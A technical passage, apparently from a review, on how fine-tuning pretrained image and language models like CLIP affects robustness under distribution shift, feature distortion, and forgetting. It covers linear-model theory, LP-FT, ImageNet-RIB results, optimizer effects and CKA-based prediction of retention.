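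The fully fine-tuned model had about as little effective robustness as the one with frozen features, so we can't tell from that score alone whether its features were intact. Averaging all the weights recovers 1.9 points, but it also mixes the original image network back in, so the gain isn't evidence of what the fine-tuned network had kept. Accuracy on ImageNet-R fell by 9.2 points with full fine-tuning and by 3.7 with only a new output layer, which hints at further damage.

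A smaller CLIP model shows the same pattern. Based on its scores in *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) and the same line, its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 falls from 6.4 points to 0.2 after full fine-tuning. With weight averaging and three other fine-tuning methods, it ends between 0.8 and 1.2. Andreassen and colleagues had found no way to keep high effective robustness at high accuracy, but in the published version of their paper (2022) they acknowledge that weight averaging keeps some of it.

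A model's answers can also remain unusual after its effective robustness is gone. For any two models, the dominance probability is the share of pictures that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. It is low between ordinary ImageNet networks, which tend to find the same pictures difficult. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this similarity helps produce the linear trend. In tests by Andreassen and colleagues, CLIP with a new output layer had no effective robustness, but its dominance probabilities were higher than those of ordinary networks, so pretraining still affected which pictures it got right.

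### Problems with the baseline

Effective robustness depends on the line as much as on the model, and some datasets have no usable line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), misleading correlations in the training data bend the line into a moon shape. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), the models that classify blood cells all scored between 98% and 99.7% in-distribution, too narrow a range to fit a meaningful line.

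Researchers also use the term for different quantities. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines effective robustness as out-of-distribution accuracy divided by in-distribution accuracy. By that definition, the ratio for the CLIP model in the table drops only from 92% to 89% when the model gets a new output layer. But the ratio for an ordinary network on the line rises from 84% to 89% over the same range of ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP's advantage disappears by this measure too. We can see this only by comparing CLIP's ratio with that of an equally accurate ordinary network.

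A more basic criticism is that measured robustness depends on the choice of in-distribution test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a set of 15 million captioned pictures. The YFCC models seemed more robust on ImageNetV2 when the in-distribution test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a test set that doesn't match its training data. This lowers its predicted score on the shifted set, which makes the model look robust.

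Shi and colleagues therefore predict out-of-distribution accuracy from two test sets, one for each kind of training data. If a model scores x on one and y on the other, the prediction is

β(x, y) = logit⁻¹(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

They fit w₁, w₂ and b to models trained on either dataset or a mixture of both. For CLIP models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web pictures, average effective robustness over four shifted test sets fell from 5.96 points when measured against one in-distribution test set to zero when measured against two. Part of this drop results from the fit itself, because these models were used to make it. But effective robustness on ImageNetV2 also fell, from 4.70 points to 0.38, for downloaded CLIP models that were not used in the fit.

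Fine-tuning appears to have a different effect when the models are judged by two test sets instead of one. After full fine-tuning on ImageNet, the LAION models that Shi and colleagues had trained averaged −1.29 points when judged by ImageNet alone and 2.01 when judged by both test sets. By the first measure, the models went from clearly robust to slightly worse than average. By the second, they had no advantage before fine-tuning, and their average did not fall afterward. The two points are weak evidence of a gain because the results varied widely between the shifted test sets, but they do suggest that some of the reported loss comes from a change in how well ImageNet matches the model's training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test on the original CLIP, because it requires a test set that matches the model's training data, which OpenAI has kept private.

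## A two-layer linear model of how fine-tuning distorts features

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' proof concerned a model with a single layer of weights, where gradient steps don't change the weights in directions that the new data lack. In a two-layer network, fine-tuning also leaves the first layer unchanged in those directions, but it changes the output layer, which takes the first layer's output as its input. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning such a network can make it perform worse on unfamiliar inputs than training only the output layer.

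### The model and its assumptions

The network computes

f(x) = vᵀBx

where the matrix B turns an input of d numbers into k features and the vector v weights the features to give the output. The right answers come from a network of the same form, y = v⋆ᵀB⋆x. Kumar and colleagues assume that the pretrained matrix B₀ is close to B⋆, apart from a possible rotation, and that the output layer starts at zero or at random values. The training inputs span only some of the d directions, while the out-of-distribution inputs also extend into others. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small.

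If X holds the training inputs, one per row, and Y the right answers, the squared error changes B at the rate

dB/dt = −2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

Each row of the update to B is a weighted sum of training inputs. If a direction u is perpendicular to all of those inputs, Xu is zero, so Bu never changes. Changes to the output layer v can still affect predictions along u, because the same v multiplies the features of every input.

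### A worked example

Take two inputs and one feature, so that the output is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and let the true function be x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has found the perfect feature, b = (1, 1). The output weight v starts at 0, and in every training example x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. With the error e = vb₁ − 1, gradient flow gives

dv/dt = −2e·b₁  db₁/dt = −2e·v  db₂/dt = 0

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b₁ makes their right sides equal, so v² and b₁² change at the same rate. Their difference, v² − b₁², therefore stays at its starting value of −1. Training ends when vb₁ = 1. Substituting b₁ = 1/v into v² − b₁² = −1 gives v⁴ + v² − 1 = 0, so v = 0.786 and b₁ = 1.272.

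The network now fits the training data exactly, but an input of 1 along x₂ produces 0.786 instead of 1, even though b₂ did not change. Training only v would have brought v to 1, which gives the correct output in both directions.

The feature still responds to x₂ exactly as it did after pretraining, so fine-tuning has deleted nothing here. The error arises because v now suits the enlarged b₁ but also multiplies b₂, which has not grown. A linear probe would show little change. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently and by equal amounts, the altered feature still accounts for 98.6% of the variance of x₁ + x₂. A new output layer can't fully repair the mismatch, because v scales both directions together. The best compromise, v = 0.868, gives 1.104 along x₁ and 0.868 along x₂. A full repair has to restore the original ratio of b₁ to b₂.

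Stopping early would not help. As v climbs from 0 to 0.786, the output along x₂ is always at least 0.21 too low. For v to reach 1, b₁ would have to be √2, and the network would then be wrong along x₁. Kumar and colleagues' general proof rests on the same dilemma, with vvᵀ − BBᵀ as the quantity that stays constant. At every moment of fine-tuning, the out-of-distribution error L satisfies

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

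Here w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆ is the true function, φ measures how far the initial output layer is from the right one, and ε is an upper limit on the error in the pretrained features. The angle θ is small if the directions missing from the training data cover everything the features respond to, and σ is small if the test inputs barely vary in some direction. With perfect features, ε is zero and the bound is positive, whereas training only the output layer reaches zero error. With imperfect features, training only the output layer usually can't fit even the training distribution exactly, but full fine-tuning can. In theory, then, full fine-tuning should have lower error in-distribution and higher error out-of-distribution than training only the output layer.

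### Ten shifted datasets

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on deep image networks, using six training sets and ten shifted test sets. On average, full fine-tuning showed the predicted trade-off, gaining about two points in-distribution and losing about seven out-of-distribution. The last column of the table gives results for their remedy, which trains the output layer first and then the whole network.

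| Training data and shifted test data | All weights | Output layer only | Output layer, then all |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL (photographs from another collection) | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 (30 broad categories), tested on new subtypes | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 (17 kinds of animal), tested on new subtypes | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
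| DomainNet sketches, tested on photographs, paintings and clip art | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images of North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet, mean of four shifted test sets | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| Mean of all ten shifted test sets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Mean in-distribution accuracy | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

Most of the seven-point loss comes from three test sets. Full fine-tuning trails by 24.2 points on DomainNet and by about 18 on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A (a set of photographs that ordinary networks tend to misclassify). On the other seven test sets, it trails by an average of 1.2 points. All three large losses occur in CLIP models. On DomainNet, full fine-tuning also trails by five points in-distribution, so unfamiliar test pictures can't account for the whole gap. Having only about 20,000 training pictures may have caused the in-distribution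 loss.

The exceptions fit the theory well. Full fine-tuning did better than training the output layer alone on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two replications, where the shift is small. It also did better on Living-17 when Kumar and colleagues started from a weaker pretrained network, scoring 71% against 66%. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for the output layer alone.

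The evidence about the features themselves is weaker. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the representations of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The out-of-distribution representations moved less, as the linear model predicts, but only 11% less, whereas in the linear model an input wholly outside the training directions would not move at all. On the satellite images, the out-of-distribution representations moved further than the in-distribution ones. These distances don't show how much of the lost accuracy is due to a mismatch between changed and unchanged features.

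### Training the output layer first

Kumar and colleagues' remedy is linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), which had existed for years as a rule of thumb. In the worked example, linear probing takes v to 1. The error is then zero, so every gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. They prove the same for any perfect pretrained features. With imperfect features, fine-tuning still has some error to correct, and they could not prove a limit on the damage it might do.

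In their experiments, the two-step method had the best average accuracy both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. It also moved the features less than ordinary fine-tuning did, by a factor of about 17 on in-distribution Living-17 pictures and 30 on CIFAR-10. The advantage does not come merely from training a better classifier, because at points in training where both methods scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10, the two-step network scored 90.2% on STL and the ordinarily fine-tuned one 81.8%. However, *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that the method is generally ineffective for large pretrained image models with little training data.

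A higher learning rate for the output layer should also help. If v learns r times as fast as b₁, the constant quantity in the example becomes v²/r − b₁². With r = 10, training ends at v = 0.957, so the error along x₂ shrinks from 21% to 4%. On Living-17, raising the output layer's learning rate tenfold increased out-of-distribution accuracy from 77.7% to 80.4%. Penalizing changes to the pretrained weights instead increased it to 80.0%, and the two-step method reached 82.6%.

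Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found a second reason why the method protects features. They approximate a short round of fine-tuning by treating the network as linear in its weights. The representation of an input x then changes by

Δφ(x) = η · Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) Vᵀδᵢ

where η is the learning rate, V the output layer's weights, δᵢ the error on training example i, and Θ a measure of how strongly a step on example xᵢ also affects x. Training the output layer first makes the errors δᵢ small, as in Kumar and colleagues' account. It also makes V large. On one small text dataset, the size of V rose from 0.95 to 24.8. A large V increases the change in the features in proportion, but it increases the resulting change in the output with its square, so the network can correct its answers with less movement of the features.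 When Tomihari and Sato enlarged V artificially in RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, the features indeed moved less.

The formula may also explain why the features of out-of-distribution pictures moved almost as far as those of the others in Kumar and colleagues' measurements. In a linear network, Θ(x, xᵢ) is zero when x is at right angles to xᵢ, but in a deep network two very different pictures can share many of the weights that produce their features, so training on one can move the features of the other.

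A large V makes the model overconfident. On another text dataset, the largest gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 64 points after the two-step method and 53 after ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing all the output scores by a constant fitted on separate data reduced the gaps to 14 and 26 points, respectively.

### Where the linear theory stops

The proofs cover linear networks with good pretrained features and a large shift. Li and colleagues also used DomainNet, but found full fine-tuning more robust than training only the output layer. They took a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned it on one kind of picture, such as clip art or infographics, and tested it on the other kinds. Kumar and colleagues had used CLIP, whose training data included both photographs and sketches. They had also warned that features from ImageNet alone might suit DomainNet too poorly for training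 only the output layer to work better. The two results are therefore compatible, but researchers need a way to measure whether features are good before they know which method works better.

The pretrained model matters in other fields too. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares models for recordings of brain activity and finds that full fine-tuning did worse than a frozen network in 28 of 109 conditions. Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions for EEGPT but raised it in 19 of 25 for CBraMod. The researchers attribute the losses to feature distortion, but they did not test this directly by training the output layer first.

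The two-step method can fail when the new task needs a feature that pretraining did not supply. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs. The correct output is the sum of m + 1 such units, and the pretrained network has m of them, plus a spare unit with very small random weights. In the first step, only the output layer trains, and the output weights on the m old features change to make up for the missing one. In the second step, those weights have to change again as the network learns the new feature, and the old features change with them, so Boursier and Flammarion conclude that the method "only delays feature distortion".

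In the simulation, with 20 old features and 4,000 examples, the two-step method distorted the old features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. Distortion was measured as the error that remained after fitting a new output layer to the pretraining task. Because the output layer was refitted, the damage must be in the features rather than in a poorly matched output layer.

Using a much higher learning rate for the output layer, or penalizing movement of the hidden weights, also kept the old features almost intact while the network learned the new one, but both methods needed many more passes through the data. Boursier and Flammarion also prove that, in the limit of an infinitely fast output layer and a vanishingly small spare unit, the number of examples needed grows with the size of the input but not with the number of old features. On Living-17, the same two methods had done worse than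 the two-step method, probably because the pretrained network already had nearly all the features it needed, since training the output layer alone gave 96.5% in-distribution accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues take the pretrained features as given, but how the network learned them can also affect fine-tuning. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear networks in which each input has its own hidden weight and output weight. Whether fine-tuning reuses the pretrained features, refines them or does both depends on how large each layer's weights were before pretraining. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers allow it to do both. The initial weight sizes also affected how well ResNets performed on new images and how well transformers performed on modular arithmetic.

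The length of pretraining also matters. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time during pretraining, strongest first. Fine-tuning then moves each learned feature towards the strength the new task needs, while a feature still at zero stays there. Suppose the old task needs a feature at strength 1 and the new one needs it at 3. If pretraining stops before the network learns the feature, the missing feature adds (1 − 0)² = 1 to the final error on the old task. If pretraining continues long enough to learn it, full fine-tuning takes it to 3, and it adds (3 − 1)² = 4. In this model the new data change the feature itself, unlike b₂ in the worked example.

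Springer and colleagues found a similar effect in OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Longer pretraining improved the model before fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) scored over 2% lower on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They didn't see this decline in a version with seven billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

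## CLIP and other web-scale image models fine-tuned on small datasets

Longer pretraining lowered OLMo-1B's scores after fine-tuning, and a larger, more varied pretraining dataset can have a similar effect in image models. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several image networks on small datasets and found that the one pretrained on two billion captioned web pictures was the least robust afterward. Most of this loss of robustness disappeared when they changed the training algorithm and lowered the learning rate.

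### Fine-tuning on one shifted dataset and testing on the others

Earlier benchmarks fine-tuned models on ImageNet and tested them on shifted versions of it. ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark) fine-tunes on the shifted versions themselves. It has eight datasets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C, ObjectNet, a set of sketches, and two sets of ImageNet photographs that software has turned into cartoons and drawings. Hwang and colleagues fine-tune a network on one dataset and test it on the other seven, then start again from the pretrained weights with the next dataset. The robustness improvement from fine-tuning on dataset i is

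RIᵢ = 1/(n − 1) · Σ over j ≠ i of [Aᵢ(j) − A₀(j)]

where n is the number of datasets, A₀(j) is the pretrained network's accuracy on dataset j, and Aᵢ(j) is its accuracy on j after fine-tuning on i. The mean of RIᵢ over all the datasets is the network's overall score. Unlike effective robustness, it makes no correction for ordinary accuracy.

A score can be positive even when accuracy falls on some kinds of images. In the paper's illustration, fine-tuning on ImageNet-R raises accuracy from 28% to 47% on sketches and from 39% to 51% on drawings, but lowers it by five points on cartoons and four on corrupted pictures. The average change is a gain of about four points.

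The main comparison used ViT-B/16, a ViT with patches 16 pixels wide. All the networks had trained on standard ImageNet (ImageNet-1K), whatever their original pretraining data, so they already had an output layer for its classes. Fine-tuning lasted ten epochs. The network pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion captioned pictures, lost 38.1 points on average, while the one pretrained on ImageNet-1K alone gained 1.3.

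The LAION-2B network's higher starting accuracy does not fully explain its decline. Before fine-tuning, the network averaged 60.4% on the eight datasets, compared with 41.8% for the ImageNet-1K network. Applying the average changes to these figures gives 22.3% and 43.1% after fine-tuning, so the LAION-2B network went from almost 19 points ahead to about 21 points behind.

The LAION-2B network had also trained on ImageNet, so the ImageNet-1K network is a rough control for it. If fine-tuning had only removed what LAION-2B added, the two networks should have ended up performing about equally well. Instead, the LAION-2B network performed far worse than the control, so fine-tuning must also have damaged abilities that ImageNet training alone can produce, or left the output layer unable to use them.

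Before fine-tuning, more pretraining data had clearly helped, with an average of 48.9% for a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k and 60.6% for one pretrained on OpenAI's 400 million captioned pictures. Hwang and colleagues also compared CLIP models that had skipped the ImageNet step and still classified pictures by comparing them with captions. These models differed in how much pretraining data they had used, and some of their losses were even larger, reaching 52.5 points with LoRA.

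Accuracy also fell sharply outside the eight datasets. Fine-tuning on Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs labeled by make and model, cut accuracy on ImageNet from 66.6% to 6.8%. Cars make up only a few of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so little in the new data required the network to keep the other classes distinct.

Springer and colleagues use the term "progressive sensitivity" for how longer pretraining makes a language model's weights more fragile under later updates. The LAION-2B network may have become fragile in the same way, but its pretraining differed from the ImageNet-1K network's in both content and amount.

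Larger models may forget less, but findings are mixed. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes earlier studies in which larger pretrained models forgot less, possibly because their hidden representations overlapped less. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports no such benefit for language models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The larger models started out more capable, but all three had lost substantial accuracy on earlier benchmarks by the time they answered science questions well.

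### Overfitting, image style and dataset size

A large network can memorize a small dataset and learn little that applies elsewhere. To check for this overfitting, Hwang and colleagues also ran a version of the benchmark in which they held out part of each fine-tuning set and kept the network that scored best on the held-out pictures. This limits memorization, but the held-out pictures come from the same source as the rest, so a network can do well on them while getting worse on pictures from other sources. Overfitting alone also can't explain the contrast between the two networks, because the ImageNet-1K network had the same architecture, and so about the same capacity to memorize, and was fine-tuned on the same pictures for just as long.

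Training on images in an unfamiliar style, such as sketches, might make a network worse at photographs. Hwang and colleagues measured how much each dataset differs from ImageNet with optimal transport, which calculates the least total movement needed to turn one collection of labeled representations into another. Networks fine-tuned on datasets further from ImageNet generally had lower ImageNet accuracy afterward, and the correlation was stronger than −0.5 for full fine-tuning. However, distance had no consistent relation to accuracy on the other shifted datasets. An unfamiliar style may therefore help explain why networks forget ImageNet, but it is a poor explanation for the losses that the benchmark measures.

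The February 2025 version of the paper links the effect to small fine-tuning sets. ImageNetV2, for example, has 10,000 images, so ten epochs in batches of 64 take about 1,560 gradient steps. If sets of that size do the most damage, a long, slow drift is unlikely to be the cause, and the size of the steps is a more plausible one.

### SGD and AdamW

Hwang and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.005 in their main experiments. When they used AdamW, another common training algorithm, with a low learning rate, the LAION-2B network's average loss fell from 38.1 points to 4.8. The CLIP models that classified by caption lost 0.9 to 2.6 points with AdamW.

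A drop of 4.8 points would leave the LAION-2B network at about 55.6%, well above the 43.1% that the ImageNet-1K network reached with SGD. The ImageNet-1K network would have to gain about 12.5 points from AdamW to catch up. So the benchmark's results with SGD are not a good reason to avoid large pretraining datasets.

The two algorithms turn gradients into weight changes differently. Leaving out momentum and weight decay, SGD changes a weight by

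Δw = −η · g

where g is the gradient for that weight and η is the learning rate. A weight with a gradient ten times as large moves ten times as far. AdamW instead uses

Δw = −η · m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays about the same from step to step, m and √v are nearly equal in size, so the weight moves by about η however large the gradient is.

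Large differences in gradient size between layers can therefore cause trouble with SGD. In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) measured gradients at the start of fine-tuning. In recent networks such as ViTs, the first layer, which converts image patches into lists of numbers, had much larger gradients than most other layers. The researchers then froze this layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights, and trained the rest with SGD. The table gives average out-of-distribution accuracy over five datasets, including Living-17, DomainNet and satellite images.

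| Network | Pretraining data | SGD | AdamW | SGD, first layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 400 million captioned pictures | 67.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | 400 million captioned pictures | 66.8 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 75.8 | 75.6 | 77.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B (a modern CNN) | ImageNet-21k | 77.3 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K, without labels | 68.2 | 70.7 | 71.9 |
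| BiT ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k | 73.1 | 73.6 | 74.4 |

The two CLIP models scored 8 and 15 points lower with SGD than with AdamW, while none of the other networks scored more than 2.5 points lower. A badly chosen learning rate can't explain this, because Kumar, Shen and colleagues tried six rates for each method and kept the one that did best on held-out in-distribution data. Overfitting is also an unlikely explanation, because a model with its first layer frozen could still use more than 99% of its weights to memorize the training images.

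After fine-tuning on DomainNet sketches, the larger CLIP model scored 33 points lower with SGD than with AdamW on photographs, and 12.6 points lower even on new sketches, the kind of image it had trained on.

Kumar, Shen and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet architecture once with SGD and once with AdamW to find out why the first layer's gradients are so large. Only the AdamW-pretrained model had outsized first-layer gradients, and it also did worse out-of-distribution when fine-tuned with SGD. A mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers therefore seems to matter more than the architecture. They also found that SGD did comparatively well when the new data resembled the pretraining data.

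These results make ImageNet-RIB's comparison of pretraining datasets hard to interpret. SGD harms web-pretrained CLIP models more than it harms networks pretrained on ImageNet, so part of the gap between the LAION-2B and ImageNet-1K networks may be due to the optimizer. Fine-tuning every network with AdamW at several learning rates, then comparing them at equal accuracy on the new dataset, would give a fairer estimate of the effect of pretraining data.

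### Freezing a layer

Hwang and colleagues used CKA to compare the LAION-2B network's representations before and after fine-tuning, layer by layer. They also froze part of the network during fine-tuning to test whether a single layer was responsible for the damage. If the frozen part had been the source, the loss should have shrunk, but it grew from 38.1 points to 50.1.

This is good evidence that the cause isn't confined to the frozen weights. It also illustrates why a low CKA score at a layer doesn't show that the layer is the cause. Each layer depends on the ones below it, so damage low in a network shows up in every layer above. If a layer is only receiving altered input, freezing it prevents it from adjusting and could make the loss worse. Kumar, Shen and colleagues instead chose their layer by the size of its gradients, and freezing it helped.

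### Training less, penalizing change and averaging weights

ImageNet-RIB also compares ways of limiting the damage. Besides LoRA and training only the last layer, they include elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which trains all the weights but penalizes changes to those that mattered most for the old task. EWC minimizes

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly small changes to the weight affect the old model's predictions. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalizes changes in the old model's outputs on the new pictures, so the weights are free to move as long as those outputs stay similar.

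Weight averaging takes place after fine-tuning. With old weights θ₀ and new weights θ₁, the averaged model is

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Hwang and colleagues tested this form and an equal average of four sets of weights: the pretrained weights and those from ordinary fine-tuning, EWC and LwF. In the February 2025 version of the paper, the four-way average had the best overall results. For the LAION-2B network, however, training only the last layer, which leaves the features unchanged, worked better than every method that changed them.

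Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights looked more dependable in earlier work. Wortsman and colleagues found that it improved CLIP's accuracy under distribution shift by one to nine points over the original model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning tends to reduce it. They fine-tuned mainly on ImageNet, which is far larger and more varied than the datasets in ImageNet-RIB. Averaging may also fail when fine-tuning has moved the weights so far that a model with weights between the old and new ones performs poorly. The large steps that SGD takes in CLIP's first layer could cause this, though nobody seems to have tested that directly.

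LoRA is no guarantee against forgetting or losing adversarial robustness. The 52.5-point loss is an extreme case, but *Least but not Last* (2026) reports that DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels, also forgot part of ImageNet when fine-tuned on new datasets with LoRA, and that the amount varied several-fold across datasets.

Fine-tuning on captioned pictures may do less harm to CLIP. *CLIP-FMoE* (2026) describes training the larger CLIP model on ShareGPT4V, a dataset of captioned pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's average score at matching pictures and captions from 63.3 to 76.7, but lowered its average accuracy at classifying pictures without further training by nearly four points. A version with added sub-networks and a gate that combines them lost less than one point. Even the ordinary method may have lost so little because caption data keep training the link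 between pictures and text that CLIP relies on for classification.

### The trade-off between new and retained accuracy

Comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning often use a different learning rate for each, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the method from the effect of step size. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (April 2026) used the same four learning rates for both methods, fine-tuning a small CLIP model 80 times on EuroSAT (satellite images labeled by land use) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (breeds of cat and dog). Xia measured how much of the model's earlier ability remained by testing its accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the original model scored 60.2% by comparing pictures with captions.

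Averaged over the EuroSAT runs, CIFAR-100 accuracy was 45.1% after LoRA and 11.3% after full fine-tuning. Comparing the two methods at the same learning rate is not fair, however, because LoRA often needs a higher one. At the lowest rate, LoRA reached only 19.1% accuracy on Pets, so it preserved CLIP's old abilities largely because it failed to learn the new task. It is fairer to compare each method at its best setting, where LoRA scored 91.9% on Pets and 51.9% on CIFAR-100, while full fine-tuning scored 91.2% and 5.0%.

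Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, also asked whether developers can predict such losses during training without labeled test data for the old abilities. The main experiment again used EuroSAT and Pets, with about 1,500 training images from each. On each dataset, it tested full fine-tuning and LoRA at four learning rates with three random seeds, for a total of 48 runs. Each run lasted six epochs and used AdamW. Retention is the percentage of CLIP's original CIFAR-100 accuracy that the fine-tuned model keeps.

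The next table lists each method at the learning rate that Xia either selected for EuroSAT or singled out when comparing the methods. The last row comes from a separate set of three full fine-tuning runs, which retained 43.9% before averaging.

| What fine-tuning trained | Accuracy on EuroSAT | Retention on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| New output layer only | 85.1 | 100 |
| Last block of layers | 88.6 | 97.1 |
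| LoRA | 95.2 | 86.4 |
| All weights | 97.2 | 41.2 |
| All weights, then averaged equally with the original | 94.5 | 90.8 |

On EuroSAT, full fine-tuning was 2.0 points more accurate than LoRA but lost more than half of what LoRA had retained. Averaging recovered most of that loss and came close to LoRA on both measures. The choice was harder on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, because LoRA retained 67.2% but reached only 80.8% accuracy on the signs, while full fine-tuning retained 7.0% and reached 94.6%.

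With AdamW, retention after full fine-tuning on EuroSAT fell from 55.0% to 3.7% as the learning rate rose from 0.000003 to 0.0001, so AdamW did not prevent forgetting by itself. Hwang and colleagues changed the algorithm and the learning rate together, so the low rate may account for much of their improvement.

Retention measures how well the new image features still match CLIP's original captions, which Xia left unchanged. Fine-tuning trained a separate output layer for EuroSAT, so nothing kept the image features aligned with the captions. Low retention may therefore mean that the earlier features survive but no longer match the captions. Training a new CIFAR-100 output layer on the fine-tuned model would show whether this is the case. The losses were also uneven, and the fully fine-tuned EuroSAT model in the table retained 83.6% of its accuracy on photographs of food.

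### Predicting CLIP's forgetting from CKA

To predict retention, Xia ran a few hundred unlabeled pictures from the new dataset through the original and fine-tuned models and calculated the CKA between them, averaged over the network's 12 blocks. At the end of training, the rank correlation between CKA and retention was 0.960 (it would be 1 if both put all the runs in the same order). CKA after the first of six epochs predicted final retention almost as well, at 0.959.

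The early prediction works because the ranking of the runs barely changed after the first epoch. The learning rate was near its peak during that epoch, and the typical run had made 40% of its total weight change by the end. With a slower start, the first epoch might be less predictive.

Xia then repeated the test on two datasets not used in the original analysis, the traffic signs and a set of textures. The correlation was 0.952 at the end of training and 0.938 after one epoch. CKA also predicted retention on food photographs and ImageNet-R, so the result doesn't depend on CIFAR-100 alone.

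These correlations make CKA look more useful for choosing a model than it was. The 48 runs used two methods and very different learning rates, so many of them were easy to rank. Within a single dataset and method, the average correlation was 0.787. A developer would usually choose among models that perform about equally well on the new task. Among EuroSAT runs within two points of the best accuracy, choosing by CKA gave a run with 50.1% retention, while a random choice would average 41.2%. Choosing by a simpler measure, the angle between the old and new final representations of each picture, gave a run with 56.9%. The data did not show that CKA was better overall than this measure or the total change in the weights.

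A clear weakness of total weight change is that it ignores where the change happens. Training only the last block at a high learning rate changed the weights more than full fine-tuning at a lower rate did, yet the model retained 83.8%, compared with 22.3% after full fine-tuning. Xia's original idea, that forgetting would show in how widely the network spreads its attention over a picture, fared worse. At the settings in the table, LoRA and full fine-tuning broadened attention by almost the same amount, 0.98% and 0.99%, despite the large difference in retention.

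## A language model trained on an artificial grammar, then on part of it

Fine-tuning on satellite images cut CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by more than half, but nobody has a list of the features CLIP used for that dataset, so it is hard to check which ones survived. Luo and colleagues instead trained language models on sequences from an artificial grammar whose rules they knew. They could then track separately whether a model still used a rule in its output and whether it could still interpret the rule in its input. As in their experiment with English and French, suppression came first, and the representations decayed much later.

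### The grammar

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced this type of grammar, the Random Hierarchy Model. Each sequence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with two symbols from the level below, further rules replace each of those with two more, and this continues down to the lowest level, which supplies the tokens that the model reads. Every symbol has several alternative rules, called synonyms. Two different symbols never produce the same pair, so each sequence has only one possible tree.

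A tiny grammar with two levels of rules shows how this works:

| Symbol | Kept rule | Deleted rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | D E | F F |
| B | E F | D D |
| C | F D | E E |
| D | x y | z z |
| E | y z | x x |
| F | z x | y y |

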